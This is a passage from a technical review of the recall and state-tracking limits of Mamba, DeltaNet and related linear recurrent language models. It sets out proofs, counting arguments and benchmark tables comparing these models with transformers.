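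Mamba-2 can solve MQAR more compactly, using its separate convolutions for B, C and the input. The layer can set B to the previous token and the input to the current one, so it stores each token under the token before it. It doesn't need one column per key, because keys can be random vectors that are nearly perpendicular to one another. A Mamba block can also solve MQAR with S4D's recurrence, where B and C are fixed. The state is then one long vector with a segment for each key, and the gate that multiplies the block's output blanks out every segment except the one for the queried key. Recall therefore doesn't strictly require selection inside the recurrence, but all three solutions rely on the short convolution to connect a value to the key before it.

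The table gives the sizes these solutions need, up to constant factors, where |V| is the number of possible values.

| Recurrence | Length of each token's vector | Columns in the state |
|---|---|---|
| S4D | κ log \|V\| | 1 |
| Mamba | κ + log \|V\| | κ |
| Mamba-2 | log κ + log \|V\| | log κ |

Huang and colleagues also trained models of many sizes on sequences of 100 tokens with 4 to 32 keys and 128 possible values. Their formulas distinguished reasonably well between the sizes that reached 100% accuracy and those that did not. Mamba-2 needed the smallest vectors.

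In MQAR, a fact never changes once the input has stated it. In the harder induction heads task, the model must recall what followed the most recent earlier occurrence of a token, so it has to discard outdated answers. Mamba has one step size for each row of the state, but this kind of solution stores facts in columns. The layer therefore cannot erase one fact without affecting others. Huang and colleagues gave each column its own step size. At every size they tried, the modified layer did at least as well as the original.

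### The counting argument

A layer that can store pairs can still store only a limited number of them. Suppose the model reads a table with N entries, each a number from 1 to N, and then gets a question that may be about any entry. There are N^N possible tables. If two different tables left the model in the same state, it would give the same answer for both when asked about an entry where they differ, and that answer would be wrong for one of them. The model therefore needs a different state for every table, which takes log₂(N^N) = N log₂ N bits. For N = 1,000, this is about 10,000 bits.

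Extra layers help only by adding memory. By Zubić and colleagues' count, a model with L layers, d numbers in each layer's state and p bits per number carries dpL bits from one token to the next, apart from a small position counter. The short convolutions also carry a few recent tokens, which add little.

The state can be much smaller when the question comes before the table. In the function-composition task of Zubić and colleagues, the starting value precedes the tables, so a one-pass program can ignore every entry except the one it needs. Their program stores only four numbers: the entry it is looking for, its position in the table, the value it has found, and the current result. For N = 1,000, each number takes about ten bits, so the program needs about 40 bits, compared with 10,000 for a model that reads the table first and has to be ready for a question about any entry.

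The counting argument also applies to attention, but a transformer's KV cache grows with the table. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) prove in *Repeat After Me* that a small transformer can copy a string using memory roughly proportional to the string's length, which is close to the least any model could use.

The chance that a model with a fixed-size state perfectly copies a random string is provably at most the number of possible states divided by the number of possible strings. A string of 300 random letters carries about 1,410 bits, so a model with 1,000 bits of state succeeds with probability at most 1 in 2⁴¹⁰. Once the state is too small to hold the string, each bit removed from it halves the best possible success rate.

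This limit conflicts with the logarithmic sizes for Mamba-2 if one reads them as holding for any number of keys. Huang and colleagues note that their construction may fail when almost all keys share one value. The key vectors are nearly perpendicular but overlap by up to ε, so with κ keys the shared value can receive interference of up to ε(κ − 1). With ε = 0.05 and 41 keys, the interference can reach 2, while the correct value scores about 1. Smaller overlaps would fix this, but they require vectors whose dimension grows like 1/ε².

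Storing κ random values takes κ log₂ |V| bits, so at any fixed precision, a state of logarithmic size must eventually fail on most random tables. The experiments with 32 keys and 128 values need only 224 bits, well below this limit.

### Evidence before 2025

Arora and colleagues found the recall gap by pretraining 17 language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They compared attention with gated convolutions, whose weights are fixed like S4's. The attention models had lower perplexity, meaning they predicted the next token better. On average, 82% of this difference came from the 6.4% of tokens that completed a word pair from earlier in the same text and were rare in training. On these tokens, an attention model with 70 million parameters outperformed a convolutional model 20 times its size.

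Jelassi and colleagues extended the comparison to Mamba. They trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 300 letters, and the transformers needed about 100 times fewer examples. When the training strings had at most 50 tokens, Mamba's accuracy on longer strings dropped to zero almost immediately, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually. They also gave pretrained models a phone book and asked for one person's number. Transformers did far better than Mamba models of similar size, even though the Mamba models had lower perplexity on ordinary text.

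*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) repeated the phone-book test with 8-billion-parameter models trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. The transformer answered almost perfectly for phone books of up to 4,096 tokens, the length of its training sequences. Mamba and Mamba-2 began to make mistakes beyond about 500 tokens, and Mamba-2 still did so after training on 3.5 trillion tokens. Their wrong answers usually had several correct digits in the right places. Waleffe and colleagues call this fuzzy memory, because the state has kept something about each entry but not enough to reproduce it.

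### Sixty-four matched training runs

These comparisons left open whether the weakness came from the recurrence itself or from other differences, such as state size or tuning effort. In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch under closely matched conditions. The models had 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens of filtered and partly rewritten web text, except for some of the 1.3-billion-parameter transformers, which trained on 2 trillion.

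Sixteen of the runs used transformers in the style of Llama, Meta's family of open models. The other 48 used the linear recurrent models Mamba-2, GLA and Gated DeltaNet (GDN). For GLA and GDN, Allen-Zhu used improved versions, GLA5 and GDN2, which shrink one parameter-heavy gate and use the saved parameters in the rest of the layer.

All the linear models split their parameters in the same proportion between recurrent layers and feed-forward networks, which process each token separately. Each block, consisting of one recurrent layer and its feed-forward network, had a state of 256 numbers per channel of the model's width. The 8-billion-parameter models had 4,096 channels, so each block's state held about a million numbers. Matching the models this way changed Mamba-2 the most. Its usual design has two recurrent layers and no feed-forward network in place of each such block, which would give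 it twice the state, so its results apply only to the matched variant.

At a given size, the linear models trained on the same text in the same order, with one documented exception. Allen-Zhu trained each configuration at two or three learning rates, chosen in a wider search, and reported the best score. One run at the largest size cost roughly $100,000, so Allen-Zhu spent the budget on different learning rates instead of repeating runs with new random seeds. If anything, the conditions favoured the linear models, which trained on sequences at least as long as the transformers' 4,096 tokens and took two to three times as many training steps on the same amount of text.

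Half of the configurations included Canon layers. A block has four places for these small added convolutions:

- before the attention or recurrent layer;
- after that layer's input projections, which produce its queries, keys and values or their equivalents;
- before the feed-forward network;
- inside the feed-forward network.

The linear models already have a short convolution at the second of the four places, so Allen-Zhu added Canon layers at the other three. In a transformer, Canon layers at all four places increase the parameter count by at most 0.15%. The transformers with Canon layers also applied positional encoding to only a quarter of each attention head's dimensions, so their results reflect both changes.

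Canon layers help with recall much as the convolution does in the hand-built Mamba solution. In "Ann 1987 … Ann", the model cannot see the year when it reads the first "Ann". A Canon layer can copy "Ann" into the vector at 1987, and a later layer can match the second "Ann" to that position and return the year.

### Recalling a birth year

Allen-Zhu's recall test consists of five statements of the form "[Name] was born in the year of [Year]", followed by a question about the first person. Unrelated Wikipedia text separates the statements, and only its length varies. The names are random and the five years are all different, between 1950 and 2009, so guessing among them would be right 20% of the time. The question is about the first person because a model could answer a question about the last person by copying the nearest year, without matching the name. Each length has 1,000 test questions,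 and the models receive no worked examples.

The table shows percent accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter models.

| Filler tokens | Transformers | Linear recurrent models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1 to 100 | 99.1 to 100 |
| 500 | 99.5 or higher | 94.9 to 98.2 |
| 2,000 | above 97 | 68.2 at best |
| 4,000 | 94.6 with Canon layers | 50.2 at best |

Without filler, every model of every size scored at least 99.1%, so the linear models could process the question and store five pairs. Adding filler lowered their accuracy, and the smaller ones declined sooner. One with 1.3 billion parameters fell to 72.5% with 500 filler tokens. With 2,000 filler tokens, no linear model scored above 73.3%, even though that length was well within the sequences they had trained on.

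Transformers also lost accuracy with long filler. With 4,000 filler tokens, which made the full prompt slightly longer than the transformers' training sequences, a standard transformer of 1.3 billion parameters scored 39.8%, against 93.1% for the one with Canon layers. With 5,000 filler tokens, the standard transformers scored between 0 and 2.6%, below the best linear models, whose accuracy fell more gradually. But at every model size and every nonzero filler length up to 4,000 tokens, the weaker of the two transformers did better than the best linear model.

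The delta rule gave no consistent advantage. The table gives percent accuracy with 2,000 filler tokens for models with Canon layers.

| Parameters | GLA5, without the delta rule | GDN2, with the delta rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 48.3 | 47.9 |
| 3 billion | 71.4 | 54.9 |
| 8 billion | 66.6 | 68.2 |

Errors at this rate compound when a task chains retrievals. If each retrieval succeeds 68% of the time and errors are independent, two in a row succeed 46% of the time. Almost every model in the same study, including transformers, failed the two-hop question even without filler, so reliable recall alone does not produce chaining.

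### Why common tests miss the gap

Long-context tests often require a model to find one artificial sentence hidden in unrelated text. In Allen-Zhu's version, the sentence assigns a "special magic number" to a word. With 500 tokens of surrounding text, all the models scored between 99.4% and 100%. In one variant, the 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 and GDN2 scored 100% at 8,000 tokens, twice the length of their training sequences.

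The result is real, but the hidden sentence makes the task easier than ordinary recall. A phrase about magic numbers gives a recurrent layer a strong signal to store what follows, which a birth year in a text full of other names and dates does not. Using only one hidden sentence also means the task barely tests whether the model can match a key, because there is no other magic number to confuse with the right one.

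Standard benchmarks don't show the recall gap because they mostly test knowledge stored in a model's weights during training, and linear models are good at this. On an average of 13 such benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter GDN2 with Canon layers scored 67.9 and a transformer with Canon layers scored 67.1. With 2,000 filler tokens, the GDN2 model recalled the birth year 68.2% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the transformer. Perplexity doesn't show the gap either. Every linear model at this size had lower perplexity on Wikipedia text than the standard transformer, but recalled birth years less reliably. Few tokens in ordinary text depend on recall, so a model that predicts the other tokens slightly better can have lower perplexity overall despite this weakness.

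The format of a benchmark also matters. After training on 1.1 trillion tokens, the Mamba-2 model of Waleffe and colleagues scored 29.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, with five worked examples in the prompt. The transformer scored 46.3%. The models had to reply with the letter of the right option. When Waleffe and colleagues removed the options from the prompt and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the text of each answer, the scores were 38.2% and 39.2%. Mamba-2 had acquired about as much knowledge as the transformer but had trouble connecting an answer to its letter in the prompt. After 3.5 trillion tokens, it had almost closed the gap on the multiple-choice version but still had difficulty with phone books.

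Tests in which a model answers questions about a supplied passage show some of the difference. On BabiLong, a set of small reasoning problems inside long irrelevant text, the best transformer with 8 billion parameters scored 55.3 and the best linear model 44.8. But these tests measure recall less directly than the birth-year test, because they also require reading comprehension or reasoning and because BabiLong scores are noisy.

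### Memory size or learning

Allen-Zhu argues that the linear models fail because they learn recall slowly, and that their state is probably large enough. The second claim can be checked with the counting argument. The 8-billion-parameter models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so an arbitrary token takes about 17 bits. With 2,000 filler tokens, the statements and the question, a prompt is about 2,100 tokens long, and storing it word for word would take about 36,000 bits. At 16 bits per number, that is about 2,200 numbers, or 0.2% of the state in one of the model's 32 blocks. The five names and years alone would take a few hundred bits, so the counting limit is far too loose to explain these errors.

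Jelassi and colleagues made the same point about copying. A state of 1,000 32-bit numbers can hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, but a model may not learn to store that many. Their Mamba models eventually learned to copy 300 letters, so the state had enough capacity, but they needed far more training examples than transformers did.

Counting bits understates the difficulty, because a layer cannot use its state like a hard disk. In GLA5 and GDN2 at the largest size, each of a layer's 32 heads adds its key-value pairs together in a single table, with keys of 128 numbers. At most 128 such keys can be exactly perpendicular to one another. If 2,000 filler tokens all wrote pairs into the same head at full strength, the pairs would overlap, and a lookup would return a mixture. A layer can avoid this by writing filler weakly or giving it keys that do not interfere with the important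 ones. It must learn to do this before the question appears, which a transformer never has to do.

The hidden-sentence results support this account. Models that lose a birth year within 2,000 tokens can keep a magic number for 8,000, so neither the size nor the decay of the state prevents them from keeping a fact that the text marks as important.

Waleffe and colleagues also ran a reversed phone-book test, in which they named the person before the phone book began. The model then has to keep only one name and one number, which needs almost no memory. Mamba and Mamba-2 did better than in the normal order, as one would expect if part of the problem is not knowing what to keep. But their accuracy still fell for phone books shorter than their training sequences. Waleffe and colleagues expect that further training on the task would help, but they did not test this.

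Comparisons between small and large models are less informative because state size changes too. Linear models recall better at 8 billion parameters than at 1.3 billion, which fits slow learning, but each block's state is also twice as large. Allen-Zhu gave every linear model the same amount of state for its width, so the study did not test a larger state with the same parameters and training. A rough comparison across studies suggests that a larger state would not be enough. The Mamba-2 model of Waleffe and colleagues had 56 recurrent layers, each with as much state as one of Allen-Zhu's 32 blocks at the same width, and it trained on three times as much text. It still failed on phone books beyond 500 tokens, although a phone book contains many more facts than five birth years.

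Allen-Zhu also does not rule out that ten times more training, or training data that requires more recall, would make linear models reliable within 4,000 tokens. Accuracy scores cannot show whether a model failed to store the year or stored it and failed to read it back. The partly correct phone numbers suggest that, at least in that test, some of the information reaches the state and is degraded either there or when the model reads it back. For longer inputs, the counting limit holds no matter what a model learns, because the number of facts it may have to recall can grow but the size of its state is fixed.

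## Applying rules in the order they arrive

When rules arrive in the order they are used, a model can apply each one immediately and then discard it, so it only has to keep track of the current state. Suppose cups A, B and C stand in places 1, 2 and 3. Swapping the cups in places 1 and 2 gives B A C, and then swapping those in places 2 and 3 gives B C A. The same two swaps in the opposite order give A C B and then C A B.

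Tracking five cups as they are swapped takes very little memory, because their 120 possible arrangements fit in 7 bits regardless of the number of swaps. Each token also directly specifies its operation, which makes the task easier than looking up values in tables provided in the input. S4 and Mamba still fail at it because their transition matrices have the wrong form, although a recurrent model ought to suit the task well.

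Researchers usually test state tracking with group word problems. A group is, roughly, a set of operations that can be chained together and undone, such as the 120 rearrangements of five objects (S₅). The model reads a sequence of operations and reports their combined effect after each one. In the smallest example, the operations are flips of a light switch, and the model reports whether the number of flips so far is odd. This task is called parity.

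### Why diagonal matrices fail

A linear recurrence can apply a swap if its transition matrix can exchange two entries of the state. Write the arrangement A B C as the numbers 1, 2, 3. The matrix that swaps the first two places has the rows

0, 1, 0

1, 0, 0

0, 0, 1

The matrix for the first swap turns 1, 2, 3 (A B C) into 2, 1, 3 (B A C). The matrix for the second swap then produces 2, 3, 1 (B C A). Applying the matrices in the other order produces 3, 1, 2 (C A B), so they do not commute.

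For each token, a Mamba layer multiplies its state by a diagonal matrix, which scales each entry separately and never moves one into another's position. Diagonal matrices commute, so if one token multiplies two entries by 0.5 and 0.9, and another multiplies them by 0.2 and 0.7, the result is 0.1 and 0.63 times the old values in either order. The layer also adds a term for each token. The total of these terms can depend on the order, but not on the old state. A Mamba layer therefore cannot rearrange the old state one way for one order of swaps and another way for the reverse order.

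S4 has a more basic problem because its transition matrix A is the same for every token. A thousand tokens therefore multiply the old state by A¹⁰⁰⁰, whatever the tokens are. Lizaire, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs* that non-linear functions between the layers cannot in general make up for this. A single layer that multiplies its state by something computed from the input can compute some state-tracking functions that no stack of layers without such a multiplication can.

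Parity depends only on the number of flips, not their order, but Mamba fails at it too. Mamba multiplies its state by factors between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.5 and an input of 1 at every flip, the state goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and approaches 2, while the switch alternates between on and off. With a factor of 1, the state counts the flips as 1, 2, 3, 4. This count has the right parity, but it grows without limit, so the rest of the network has to tell odd from even for numbers larger than any in training. A factor of −1, which is outside Mamba's range, solves the problem. With an input of 1 at every flip, the state goes 1, 0, 1, 0, and a "leave" token keeps the state unchanged with a factor of 1 and an input of 0.

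Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, prove that any linear recurrent model with fixed precision and a finite number of layers can solve parity at every length only if some transition matrix has an eigenvalue that is negative or complex. This rules out the original DeltaNet, whose matrix is not diagonal but has eigenvalues between 0 and 1.

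### Two classes of circuits

A negative factor does not solve the five-cups problem. The main result on that problem comes from *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024), which compares these models with circuits. A circuit is a network of simple logic gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Depth measures how long the computation takes when everything that can run in parallel does.

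The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays fixed and whose number of gates grows only polynomially with the length of the input. Each gate can take any number of inputs, and the circuits can include threshold gates, which output 1 if at least a set number of their inputs are 1. In the class NC¹, each gate takes at most two inputs, but the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹.

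Composing permutations is in NC¹. Given 1,024 swaps, a circuit can combine neighbours in pairs to get 512 rearrangements, combine those in pairs to get 256, and finish after ten rounds. Doubling the number of swaps adds one round. For five objects, the problem is NC¹-complete, so a fixed-depth method for it would yield one for every problem in NC¹. Complexity theorists widely conjecture that no such method exists, but no one has proved it.

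Merrill and colleagues prove that S4, Mamba and transformers with a fixed number of layers all lie in TC⁰, the transformer part being an earlier result. If the conjecture holds, none of these models can compose rearrangements of five objects at every length. The proof writes the state as a sum, which after three tokens is

h₃ = B₃x₃ + A₃B₂x₂ + A₃A₂B₁x₁

Fixed-depth circuits can add up long lists of numbers, so the only possible difficulty is multiplying the transition matrices. In S4, each product is a power of one matrix, and in Mamba it splits into separate products of ordinary numbers. Fixed-depth circuits can compute both, so they can also compute a fixed stack of layers. This argument fails for general matrices that change from token to token.

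The proof assumes numbers whose bit count grows with the logarithm of the input length. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) extends the result to numbers with polynomially many bits, so even that much precision would not help. The result implies that a model answering without writing out steps needs more layers as the sequence gets longer, but it does not rule out solving the task at any particular length.

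The five-object problem also turns up outside mathematics. Merrill and colleagues' examples are Python code that swaps elements of a list, a story in which people trade coins, and a record of chess moves. Six black moves can exchange two black pieces while White moves one piece back and forth, so a long enough game can encode any sequence of swaps. The proof for chess covers notation that gives only the starting and ending squares, and standard notation, which also names the piece, may be easier.

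### Why three cups are easier than five

Three cups avoid the obstacle because their arrangements break down into two simpler counts. The six arrangements form two rings:

- first ring: A B C, B C A, C A B
- second ring: B A C, C B A, A C B

We can number the arrangements in each ring 0, 1 and 2. Every swap moves the cups from one ring to the other, so one layer can track the ring by counting swaps modulo 2. A second layer can track the number. Swapping the cups in places 1 and 2 leaves the number unchanged. Swapping those in places 2 and 3 subtracts 1 if the cups are in the first ring and adds 1 if they are in the second, modulo 3.

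Starting at A B C, swapping places 1 and 2 leads to number 0 in the second ring, and then swapping places 2 and 3 leads to number 1 in the first ring, which is B C A. In the reverse order, the number goes from 0 to 2 and stays there, which gives C A B. Each layer only adds, and the order of the swaps affects the result through the sign that the first layer passes to the second. Groups that break down in this way are called solvable. The rearrangements of four objects also form a solvable group, but those of five or more do not.

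Merrill and colleagues tested whether this difference shows up in trained models. They used three groups with 60 elements each. The first was addition modulo 60, the second was a solvable group in which order matters, and the third was the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. For each sequence length, they looked for the smallest number of layers that gave more than 90% accuracy.

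A classical recurrent network, which applies a non-linear function to its state at every step, needed one layer for all three groups at every length. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as sequences grew longer for the two groups in which order matters. The theory predicts this only for the five-object group. The growth for the other group may occur because these models can compute only part of TC⁰, or because training fails to find solutions that exist. Transformers needed at least as many layers as S4 and Mamba, and often more.

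Merrill and colleagues also tested IDS4, a modified S4 in which each token determines a full transition matrix. It solved all three problems with one layer. But full matrices take a lot of computation, since a state of 100 numbers requires 10,000 matrix entries per token, and long products of them can make the state explode or vanish. The later repairs get the same effect from matrices that are more stable and take less computation.

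### Swaps from negative eigenvalues

DeltaNet already has a suitable form. Its transition matrix is

A = I − β k kᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, k is the key, a vector of length 1, and β is a number between 0 and 1. The matrix shrinks the part of the state that lies along k by a factor of 1 − β and leaves the rest alone. Grazzi and colleagues allow β to go up to 2, so that this factor can be as low as −1.

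Take k = (1, −1)/√2. Then k kᵀ has the rows 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, 0.5. The original limit of β = 1 gives

0.5, 0.5

0.5, 0.5

which turns the values 5 and 3 into 4 and 4. The difference between them is gone. With β = 2 the matrix becomes

0, 1

1, 0

which turns 5 and 3 into 3 and 5. Geometrically, this is a reflection. With three places, the key (1, −1, 0)/√2 swaps the first two and (0, 1, −1)/√2 swaps the last two, so a single layer can follow the cups exactly.

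The change requires no extra computation. In Mamba, the corresponding change replaces each decay factor s with 2s − 1, which lies between −1 and 1, so the old state cannot explode.

Grazzi and colleagues trained models on sequences of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on lengths from 40 to 256. In the arithmetic tasks, the model must compute the value of an expression modulo a fixed number. The table gives the best score from three runs, on a scale where 0 is equivalent to guessing and 100 is perfect.

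| Model | Parity | Arithmetic without brackets | Arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Mamba, original | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| Mamba, factors from −1 to 1 | 100 | 24 | 12 |
| DeltaNet, original | 2 | 31 | 19 |
| DeltaNet, eigenvalues from −1 to 1 | 100 | 97 | 26 |

Mamba gained much less than DeltaNet on arithmetic because its transition matrices are diagonal with real entries. If the same token keeps arriving, a state updated by such a matrix eventually settles or alternates between two values, so it cannot cycle through three. In a second theorem, Grazzi and colleagues prove that counting modulo any number that is not a power of two requires complex eigenvalues, at least in the product of several transition matrices. Real diagonal matrices and their products never have complex eigenvalues.

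Two reflections in a row make a rotation. With three cups, for example, two different swaps in a row move every cup one place around a circle. In an expression such as 3 + 2 + 4, each addition takes two tokens, so DeltaNet can apply two reflections per addition, enough for one rotation.

The same reasoning predicts which rearrangements are hard for DeltaNet. One reflection per token is enough to swap two objects, but moving three objects in a circle takes two reflections, and rearranging five objects can take up to four. Grazzi and colleagues tested this by restricting which rearrangements from S₅ could appear as inputs. When every input either swapped two objects or left all of them in place, a one-layer DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues learned the task fully, while a five-layer DeltaNet without them barely generalized beyond the training length.

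With rearrangements of up to three objects, all models did worse, though five-layer models with negative eigenvalues still generalised well to longer sequences. With unrestricted rearrangements, no model got whole sequences right, even at length 30. When each rearrangement used four tokens, which gave the model four reflections, the five-layer DeltaNet stayed accurate up to about 50 rearrangements. Mamba did poorly in every version, with or without negative eigenvalues.

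### Several reflections per token

*DeltaProduct* (2025) builds the extra reflections into the layer. For each token, it updates the state n_h times, each time with its own key and its own β. The transition matrix is then a product of n_h DeltaNet-style matrices, which equals the identity plus a matrix of rank at most n_h. With n_h = 1 the model is DeltaNet, and as n_h grows the transition matrix approaches a general matrix. The computation needed to apply it to the state grows in proportion to n_h.

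Four updates per token are therefore enough for S₅, and one layer can represent the task exactly. Grazzi and colleagues also prove that layers with enough reflections can simulate any finite-state machine, including one that resets to a fixed state. Their construction may need a number of layers that grows exponentially with the number of states, but they suspect far fewer would be enough.

Training may not find an exact solution even when the model can represent one, and a small error in β compounds over a long sequence. If a layer learned β = 1.98 instead of 2, each swap would shrink the difference between the two values by 2%, and after 100 swaps of the same pair only 13% of it would remain. A later layer can read the shrunken difference only until it becomes too small.

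### Rotations in Mamba-3

Mamba-3 solves the counting problem without reflections. Lahoti and colleagues make the state complex-valued, which amounts to grouping its entries in pairs and treating each pair as a point in the plane. Leaving out a further term for the previous token's input, the update is

hₜ = αₜ R(θₜ) hₜ₋₁ + γₜ Bₜ xₜ

where R(θₜ) rotates each pair by an angle that the layer computes from the current token. For parity, each flip rotates the point by half a turn. For addition modulo 5, each unit is worth 72 degrees. The numbers 3, 2 and 4 rotate the point by 216, 144 and 288 degrees, or 648 in total. That is one full turn and 288 degrees, so the answer is 4.

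S4 also used complex numbers, but its rotation was the same for every token. Mamba dropped complex numbers for simplicity. Mamba-3 makes the angle depend on the token. This adds little computation because the model rotates B and C by the accumulated angle instead of rotating the state itself. Transformers often encode position with a similar rotation, but its angle depends only on the position.

Lahoti and colleagues ran the same three tasks as Grazzi and colleagues, with the same scale. GDN here is the version with negative eigenvalues.

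| Model | Parity | Arithmetic without brackets | Arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 0.9 | 47.8 | 0.9 |
| Mamba-3 without rotation | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Mamba-3 with rotation by position only | 1.6 | 20.7 | 2.6 |
| Mamba-3 | 100 | 98.5 | 87.8 |
| GDN | 100 | 99.3 | 93.5 |

Mamba-2 did no better than chance on parity and on arithmetic with brackets, but it did beat chance on arithmetic without brackets. The comparison between versions of Mamba-3 is better controlled, because only the rotation changes, and it shows that the rotation angle has to depend on the token.

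However, rotations in a plane commute, so turning by 216 degrees and then by 144 gives the same result as turning by 144 first. One Mamba-3 layer can therefore add, but it cannot track the cups, where order matters. Stacked layers could in principle track three cups using the two counts described above, but tracking five cups cannot be broken down into counts this way.

### Adding a reflection to Mamba-3

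Fujii and Yamakita (2026), in *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3*, published in September 2026, combined the two ideas. They kept Mamba-3's decay dₜ, rotations and input terms and added a reflection to the transition:

hₜ = (dₜ I − βₜ kₜkₜᵀ) hₜ₋₁ + input terms

Here βₜ lies between 0 and 2. Without the second term, all transitions are multiples of the identity and commute. With it, the difference between the two orders of multiplication is

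AᵢAⱼ − AⱼAᵢ = βᵢβⱼ (kᵢ · kⱼ)(kᵢkⱼᵀ − kⱼkᵢᵀ)

This is zero when the keys are perpendicular or parallel. The keys for swapping places 1-2 and 2-3 have a dot product of −1/2, so the order of the swaps matters. The keys for swapping places 1-2 and 3-4 are perpendicular, so the order doesn't matter, as with real cups.

Fujii and Yamakita trained small models on sequences of up to 64 operations, with three runs each. For S₅, the only inputs were the four swaps of neighbouring objects. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the final position. Guessing on S₅ gives about 1.7%.

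| Model | Adding 64 numbers modulo 5 | 64 swaps of five objects | 128 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-3, one block | 99.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Mamba-3, four blocks | 100 | 52.9 | 2.3 |
| Mamba-3 with reflection, one block | 100 | 100 | 99.6 |
| DeltaProduct, four updates per token | 99.5 | 100 | 99.9 |
| GDN with negative eigenvalues | 84.4 | 100 | 100 |
| IDS4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Adding the reflection raised accuracy from chance to near-perfect. Extra Mamba-3 blocks helped at the training length but not at twice that length, which fits the result that longer sequences require more ordinary layers. Every input was a swap, so one reflection per token was enough. The experiment did not test the harder case of arbitrary rearrangements.

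Mamba-3's rotations, which help with counting, hurt performance on longer sequences of swaps. In five further runs, the model with both the rotations and the reflection averaged 55% at 512 swaps and 3% at 2,048. When Fujii and Yamakita removed the rotations and kept the reflection, all five runs were perfect up to 512 swaps and averaged 67% at 2,048. They suggest that the rotations make the state depend on accumulated angles that this task does not need.

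Another test is a shell game. A ball goes under one of five identical cups, and the model receives only the cups' coordinates as neighbouring cups change places. At the end, it has to reach for the cup with the ball. With up to 16 swaps and fixed timing, the model with the reflection always succeeded, and DeltaProduct almost always did. Plain Mamba-3 succeeded 43% of the time with one block and 75% with four.

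The models' results diverged when the length of each movement and pause varied at random. At 128 swaps, eight times the training maximum, the model with the reflection still succeeded 88% of the time. DeltaProduct succeeded 22% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. IDS4, which had solved every word problem, reached only 28% even with fixed timing and often failed when no cups moved. The comparison used only three runs per model, and the models had unequal numbers of parameters. Even so, success on abstract swaps does not guarantee success when the model must first recognise each swap from changing coordinates.

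### A non-linear update

All of these repairs keep the update linear in the state. Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, return to the older approach of applying a non-linear function at every step. Their state H is a matrix, as in linear attention, and the update is

Zₜ = tanh(Hₜ₋₁W + kₜvₜᵀ)

Hₜ = fₜHₜ₋₁ + (1 − fₜ)Zₜ

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, W is a fixed, learned matrix, and the gate fₜ depends only on the current token. Such a layer can simulate any finite-state machine.

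Mishra and colleagues trained several models on rearrangements of three objects, using sequences of length 128, and tested them on lengths up to 512. M²RNN and the GRU, a classical recurrent network with gates, were at least 99.5% accurate at every length tested. DeltaProduct with a decay gate and two reflections per token was nearly perfect up to length 256 and then declined, although two reflections are enough for three objects in theory. GDN with negative eigenvalues failed to learn the task. This is consistent with its success on swaps in the other study, because two of the rearrangements move all three objects in a circle, and one reflection cannot produce those.

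The non-linear models may generalise better because tanh can correct errors. Suppose a state should hold either 1 or −1 but has drifted to 0.5. The function tanh(3h) moves it back to about 0.91, and a second application moves it to about 0.99. A linear update multiplies the error along with the rest of the state. Mishra and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would account for the decline of a linear model that can represent the exact solution.

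The non-linearity slows training. Two tanh updates do not combine into one as two linear updates do, so the layer has to process the sequence one token at a time. Mishra and colleagues limit the slowdown by using the layer sparingly. When they replaced a single recurrent layer of a larger model with M²RNN, training speed stayed within 6% of the original.

### Tracking variables in Python

Group word problems provide the correct state after every step, whereas a language model learns only by predicting the next token. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turns the S₅ problem into records of Python sessions, in which commands rearrange the values of five variables and occasional print statements reveal part of the current state. A model has to follow the commands to predict the printed output.

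In the first experiment, the transformer Qwen3-0.6B was fine-tuned on sessions of 64 commands. When the commands were simple swaps, its accuracy dropped quickly as print statements became rarer. When they were arbitrary rearrangements, it did not learn the task at all.

They then trained three models of 280 million parameters from scratch: a transformer, the original DeltaNet, and DeltaNet with eigenvalues from −1 to 1. The training sessions had 8 to 64 commands, with a print statement after every 1, 2, 4 or 8 of them. Only the DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues learned the task reliably. In all five runs, it also stayed accurate on longer sessions with rarer print statements than in training, such as 128 commands with a print statement after every 16. The transformer did not learn to track the state even on the training sessions.

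The trained DeltaNet relied on the mechanism that the theory describes. In layer 12, one head consistently set β to about 2, the value that produces an exact reflection, and its keys varied along far fewer directions than those of any other head. Siems and colleagues then limited β to the original range in one head at a time. Accuracy fell sharply when they limited this head and did not change when they limited any other head in the layer. Since the two DeltaNets differ only in the range of β, the original DeltaNet and the transformer both failed at least partly because they lacked an operation.

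The text of a real program often does not show what a command did. A line may swap two variables only if a random number is below 0.5, or its effect may depend on an external server's reply. The model then has to track the probability of each possible state, which is harder for a linear recurrence.

Suppose a program is in state 2 or state 3, each with probability 1/2. At every step, it moves to state 1 with probability 1/2, and a print statement then shows that it has not moved. The correct probabilities for states 2 and 3 are then 1/2 each again. To compute them, the model must discard the probability of state 1 and divide the other two by their sum. A linear update cannot do this division because the divisor depends on the probabilities. It can only keep the undivided values, which halve at each step (1/4, 1/8, 1/16). Their ratio stays correct, so a later layer could rescale them, but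 in 16-bit floating point (FP16) they become zero after about 24 steps.

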